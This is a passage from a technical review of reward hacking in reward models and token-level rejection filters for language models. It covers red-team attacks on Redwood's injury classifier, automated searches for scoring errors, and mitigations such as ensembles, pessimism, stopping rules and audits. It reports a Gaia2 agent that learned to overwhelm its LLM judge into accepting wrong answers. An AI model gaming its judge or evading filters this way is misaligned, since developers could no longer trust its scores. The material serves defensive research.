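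False acceptances also seem to do more damage in training than false rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks where an exact checker can judge every reasoning step, then trains models against deliberately flawed versions of that checker. Verifiers that were too lenient did more harm than those that were too strict for the same amount of corruption. This fits the blind-spot example, since a false acceptance rewards the model for producing more of the same mistake, while a false rejection removes some useful training text.

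Training a model can also expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, researchers trained an agent using the benchmark's verifier as its reward. The agent learned to include increasingly complicated material in its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and caused it to accept wrong answers. The researchers then stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output.

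### Deliberate attacks

People can also search for a filter's errors, and they don't need many samples to do it. The most detailed study of such attacks on a draw-and-reject system is still the 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They chose a simple task so they could aim for very high reliability. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on human labels, rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce or worsen a physical injury. The program drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one, stopping after 100 attempts if it accepted none.

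The classifier judged whole sentences instead of tokens, but the generator's weights stayed fixed, as in a token-level system. Ziegler and colleagues rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2 per cent. At this threshold, the classifier rejected about 30 per cent of randomly chosen sentences. The rate rose to 50 to 60 per cent during redrawing, because prompts with low acceptance rates take up more draws. People still rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, preferring them 49 per cent of the time.

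In ordinary stories, about 2.4 per cent of unfiltered sentences contained an injury. The first classifier, which had seen no deliberate attacks, missed 2 of 2,447 such sentences and accepted about 74 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, about 0.003 per cent of accepted sentences would then contain an injury. The estimate that accounts for redrawing gave the same figure, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.007 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger, because a few missed errors on prompts with low acceptance rates could raise the figure substantially.

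People found the classifier trained on ordinary stories easy to fool. Contractors wrote examples that described injuries indirectly, and Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on these examples and automatic paraphrases of them. They later gave contractors a tool that showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements. In an informal test, one contractor found a successful example every 20 minutes with the tool and every three and a half hours without it.

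Adversarial retraining on all three sources roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, but did not come close to preventing them from finding one. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the final failure rate was 0.002 per cent, well within the uncertainty of the initial rate. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that training hadn't fixed.

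Two features of the experiment make the attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. First, contractors could write any sentence, including ones the story generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this on purpose because they expected future AI systems to try to get around filters themselves. Second, while collecting the training examples, contractors only had to bring the score below 5 per cent, about 25 times the final threshold.

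Newer work automates the search and restricts it to plausible text. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to find its own errors, one token at a time. To find good answers with low scores, they take the most likely next tokens from a language model trained on people's preferences and pick one that lowers the reward score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a second language model on reversed preferences and pick tokens that raise the score. They then retrain the reward model on corrected comparisons, made from variants of only the 5 per cent of training pairs it had ranked most confidently.

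This search is a warning for token-level rejection models because it finds scoring errors while proposing only likely tokens and leaving the language model's weights unchanged. MARA's network also chooses among likely tokens, and training it against Beaver could lead to similar errors. Bad answers with high scores seem to be easier to find than good answers with low scores. Prompts written without access to the reward model and random changes to the text both produced the first kind but failed to produce the second.

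Retraining made the reward models 35 to 45 per cent more robust on average to changes such as added length, repetition and misspelling, without making them less accurate on ordinary comparisons. Pathmanathan and Huang did not have people relabel the new examples. They assumed that the altered answers remained good or bad as intended, and used Gemini to check a sample. Where that assumption is wrong, retraining would teach the reward model the wrong preference. Their robustness tests also use a fixed set of changes, whereas the Redwood contractors could keep adapting to each new classifier.

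## Ways to reduce and detect these failures

A developer can try to prevent these failures by improving the scorer, by limiting how strongly the system selects for high scores, or by stopping when few tokens pass. These methods don't remove every failure, so the developer also has to measure those that remain. Researchers tested most of these methods on complete texts, and a token-level rejection model would need modified versions of them.

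### Combining several scorers

An ensemble combines the scores of several models that do the same task. If one reward model overrates a bad answer and the others don't, the combined score stays low. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. On familiar Reddit summaries, the standard deviation of these models' accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

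Ensembles of five separately pretrained models worked best. In best-of-N selection, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's output 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model.

The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data they can all be wrong in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

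*UMM-RM* (2025) lists kinds of ensemble that use fewer computing resources, such as models that share most of their layers. A token-level rejection model hardly needs to save resources this way, because five copies of MARA's network would have only 20 million parameters in total and could all read the same hidden state. However, the copies would also share a pretrained base model, which was the less useful arrangement above, and copies trained against Beaver would share Beaver's errors. Training each copy against a different reward model would probably help more.

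The rule for combining the copies also matters more for tokens than for whole texts. Suppose each of five networks independently rejects 1 per cent of the base probability at every step. If all five must accept a token, the filter rejects nearly 5 per cent, and the KL divergence over 200 tokens rises from the 2 nats of a single network to 10. A majority vote avoids this increase, but it lets through any token that three networks overrate.

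### Retraining on the filtered system's own text

A value estimator trained on ordinary base-model text may misjudge the prefixes that its own filter creates. Imitation learning has a standard remedy called DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in the same paper as the bound that grows with uTε. The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new labels together. A version for a rejection model could work like this:

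1. Run the base model with the filter and save the prefixes, including those that refused tokens would have created.
2. Let the base model finish each prefix without the filter.
3. Have a trusted judge label each finished text safe or unsafe.
4. Add the labels to the original training data, retrain the network, and repeat.

The filter is off in step 2 because the value of a prefix depends on what the base model would write next. Filtered endings would train the network to predict a different quantity, which would change with every new version of the filter. One ending per prefix is enough for training because the noise in the labels averages out over many similar prefixes. Measuring the value of a single prefix to within 0.1 can take about 100 endings. Without the refused tokens, the network would get no evidence about which of its rejections were wrong.

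This procedure corrects for unfamiliar prefixes but not for wrong labels. MARA already trains on text that its own decisions produce, so more Beaver scores would add little. Labels from people could correct the Beaver errors that MARA has learned to exploit. Nobody appears to have published a test of this procedure on a token-level rejection model. The closest evidence is Redwood's adversarial training, which made new failures harder to find but did not eliminate them.

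### Limiting how strongly a system selects

Pessimism means giving less weight to high scores where the scorer could be badly wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, base their version on an inequality. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's answers. For any policy that selects among those answers,

average error on the policy's answers ≤ ε × √C

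C is how many times likelier the policy is than the base model to produce an answer, averaged over the policy's answers. The base model has C = 1, and a filter that keeps one answer in 50 has C = 50. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the inequality guarantees an average error of at most 0.2 when C is 4, but it guarantees nothing when C is 100.

Best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely, so its worst-case error grows with √N. Huang and colleagues instead penalise C directly. Their algorithm weights answers as constrained pessimistic sampling does, but without the safety filter, and β again sets how cautious it is. They prove that with a well-chosen β, no other method can guarantee a loss smaller by more than a constant factor, and that drawing more answers does not weaken this guarantee. Best-of-N matches the guarantee only if the base model gives a reasonable probability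 to every answer that an ideal policy would write, whereas their algorithm needs this only on average.

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, Phi-3-Mini generated up to 8,192 answers to each question. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent, while pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for pessimism but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 draws.

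Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer a different measure of success. Because reward models learn from comparisons, Sriraman and Block count how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal by this measure, and that the method of Huang and colleagues can do far worse than a simpler method, which draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the simpler method picks one of the 50 highest-scoring answers. For large N, this is a hard filter on complete texts that keeps the best 5 per cent, so the proof supports accepting any good answer rather than insisting on the highest-scoring one.

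The inequality also covers token-level filters. A hard filter with the same Z at each of n steps has C = 1/Zⁿ. Over 200 tokens, the average error is at most 1.1ε if the filter refuses 0.1 per cent of the probability at each step, and at most 2.7ε if it refuses 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the limit is about 38,000ε, which is too large to be useful. To match M = 20 over the same length, a filter could refuse only about 1.5 per cent per step. A pessimistic token filter would therefore need a limit on its total effect across the text.

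### Penalising unfamiliar text

Yu and colleagues consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers, including good ones. Their alternative, called caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and lowers its score accordingly.

1. The base model answers a set of training questions, and the reward model reads the answers.
2. A smaller network learns to predict the reward model's hidden state at a chosen layer.
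3. For each new answer, the program measures the squared error of this prediction.
4. It subtracts λ times the error from the reward score and returns the answer with the highest result.

The small network should predict well on text like its training data and badly elsewhere, so a large error signals unfamiliar text. These are the percentages of correct picks from 512 answers:

| Questions | Reward score only | Familiarity only | Both |
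|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the other two rows show how well caution works under distribution shift. In both rows, ignoring the reward score worked best. The penalty prevented most of the damage, but it couldn't make the reward model useful on questions that were too hard for that model.

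When the small network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state, accuracy on GSM8K reached at most 74.9 per cent at N = 512, compared with 81.0 per cent for caution in the same experiment. Networks that predicted the hidden state more accurately did slightly worse, probably because they also predicted it well on unfamiliar text.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The answer also did not follow the required format, so part of caution's benefit may come from detecting formatting errors.

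In a token-level version, a small network could predict the first-layer output of the rejection network, and the program could subtract the prediction error from the acceptance score. This would take little extra compute because the base model has already computed the hidden state. Setting the threshold is harder, because an unusual prompt could raise the penalty on every token and make the filter reject them all. Conformal calibration could set the threshold for familiar prompts, but its guarantee wouldn't hold for unusual ones.

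Familiar text can also be harmful. If the base model often gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of prompt, a network trained on its output will score those answers as familiar. Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning questions with known answers.

### Adjusting the weight of the base model

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, change how much the base model's own probabilities count. With one reward model, their method (a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool") makes

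P(answer) proportional to (base probability)^α × exp(β × proxy score)

Raising α above 1 favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. With α = 2 and β = 0, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. β sets the influence of the proxy score, and a negative β reverses it. Wang and colleagues choose both settings using 200 examples with known answers. HedgeTune also uses true rewards to tune the influence of the proxy score, but it leaves α at 1.

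In one test, Wang and colleagues worked directly with next-token probabilities. A model answered multiple-choice questions, some with images, by writing a single letter. It was right 63.4 per cent of the time with ordinary sampling and 66.1 per cent when it always chose the most likely letter. They paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. As they made the reward model worse, tuning reduced its influence, and accuracy fell to roughly the base model's level instead of continuing to fall with the reward model's accuracy. When they allowed negative β, a very bad reward model became useful again because it reliably favoured wrong answers, but few real reward models are likely to be wrong so consistently.

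Their second test used complete answers to GSM8K questions and scored them by the likelihood that four language models assigned to them. The method usually beat best-of-N, but part of the gain probably came from a stronger model scoring a weaker one's answers. When Gemma-3-1B (43.7 per cent accurate) wrote the answers, tuning gave most of the weight to Phi-3.5-mini (81.5 per cent). No method helped much when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers.

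Neither test shows what happens when a program applies the formula at every token of a long answer. The proxy score would then have to estimate each prefix's value. Tuning would also require more labelling, because each setting of α and β would produce new text. With complete answers, Wang and colleagues can reuse the same labelled candidates for every setting, because α and β affect only which candidate the program picks.

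### Stopping instead of forcing a token

When MARA's network rejects every other candidate, the program accepts the last one. It could instead return a refusal, or hand the prompt to another model or a person. *LEMON* (2026) describes a monitor with such a rule, which checks the text as the language model writes, withholds the first token it flags and ends the answer there. The user may already have seen everything before that token, so a developer worried about partial answers would have to withhold the answer until it is complete.

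Other systems stop early to save computing time. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) describes one that discards unpromising texts partway through when generating training data. It generated up to 84.7 per cent fewer tokens on a mathematics competition. This suggests that failed reasoning can be spotted early, but it doesn't show that a rejection model can spot harmful answers early.

With a hard filter, the simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of refusals in a row. If the limit is ten, a step with Z = 0.01 stops the text 90 per cent of the time, and a step with Z = 0.5 stops it only 0.1 per cent of the time. Over 200 steps with Z = 0.5, however, 18 per cent of texts would be stopped. The strictest version is whole-text rejection, which abandons the text at the first refusal and starts again.

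A filter that refuses fewer tokens would reach fewer dead ends. *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (2025) proposes refusing fewer tokens in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. The method refuses a drafted token only if it would lower the expected quality of the finished text, assuming the larger model writes the rest. A rejection model could likewise refuse only tokens that clearly lower the value of the prefix. It would need a classifier to recognise these tokens, and it would accept any that the classifier missed.

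### Acceptance mass as a warning

A program could also sum −log Z as it generates text. The running total is the logarithm of the factor by which the filter has raised the probability of the text so far, and a sharp rise means that the filter is rejecting most of the tokens the base model proposes. Lipkin and colleagues use a low Z to detect dead ends, but nobody appears to have tested the running total as a warning of reward hacking.

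Stopping the program before the total exceeds 3 nats would guarantee that no text it delivers is more than e³, or about 20, times as likely as under the base model. A type of bad answer that the base model writes once per million prompts could then reach users at most about 20 times per million. But with a strict filter, the program would stop often. If the filter refuses 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the total reaches 3 nats after about 300 tokens. If it refuses 10 per cent, the total reaches 3 nats after about 28.

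The program can estimate the total without computing Z. If it draws tokens independently and refuses r of them before accepting one, it can add 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r to the total, or nothing if r is 0. The chance of at least j refusals is (1 − Z)ʲ, so on average it adds the sum of (1 − Z)ʲ ÷ j over all j ≥ 1, which equals −log Z. The estimate is noisy for a single text, and the guarantee above requires the exact value, but the average over many texts gives the KL divergence with almost no extra computation.

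The main weakness is that false acceptances don't lower Z, so no warning appears if a rejection model wrongly accepts everything on an unfamiliar topic. The running total can reveal heavy filtering, but developers need other checks to detect too little filtering.

### Auditing the delivered text

The most important check is to evaluate the model with a judge that played no part in training. Eisenstein and colleagues show that this judge has to be quite independent. They evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM-2, a general language model that hadn't seen those data. They found more reward hacking with PaLM-2. By the same reasoning, a new Beaver model trained on the old preference data would be a weak check on MARA.

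An audit of a rejection model could have four steps:

1. Run the system at several thresholds, and once without the filter. Record the KL divergence and the share of tokens refused at each setting.
2. Plot the proxy score and the outside judge's score against the KL divergence. If the proxy score keeps rising while the outside score falls, the system is over-optimising.
3. Have people label a random sample of accepted texts. Give them a second sample of the texts with the highest proxy scores or the most refusals, and report it separately because it isn't typical.
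4. Report results separately for familiar prompts and for each kind of unfamiliar prompt.

Step 4 matters because a serious failure on unfamiliar prompts can have little effect on the average. If one prompt in 20 is unfamiliar, a system that is right on 99 per cent of familiar prompts and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones is right on about 97 per cent overall.

### How many texts to check

Showing that failures are rare takes many checks. If a fraction p of texts are failures, the chance of finding none in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n checks find no failures, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no failures. Finding no failures on 199 prompts, the size of MARA's main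 test, would show only that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent.

If the checks find one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 checks. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of failures, the number of checks needed rises from 30,000 to 37,500. If it also flags 1 per cent of good texts by mistake, people have to review about 375 false alarms.

The checks must also be independent. A developer who collects 100 answers to each of 300 prompts has 30,000 texts, but failures tend to cluster on particular prompts. In the worst case, there are only 300 independent checks, and the limit is 1 per cent.

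The result applies only to the kind of text sampled. A claim about medical questions in Arabic, for example, needs its own 30,000 checks. The texts checked should be the ones users would receive, after any redrawing or ranking. Random checks also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, as the Redwood experiment showed.
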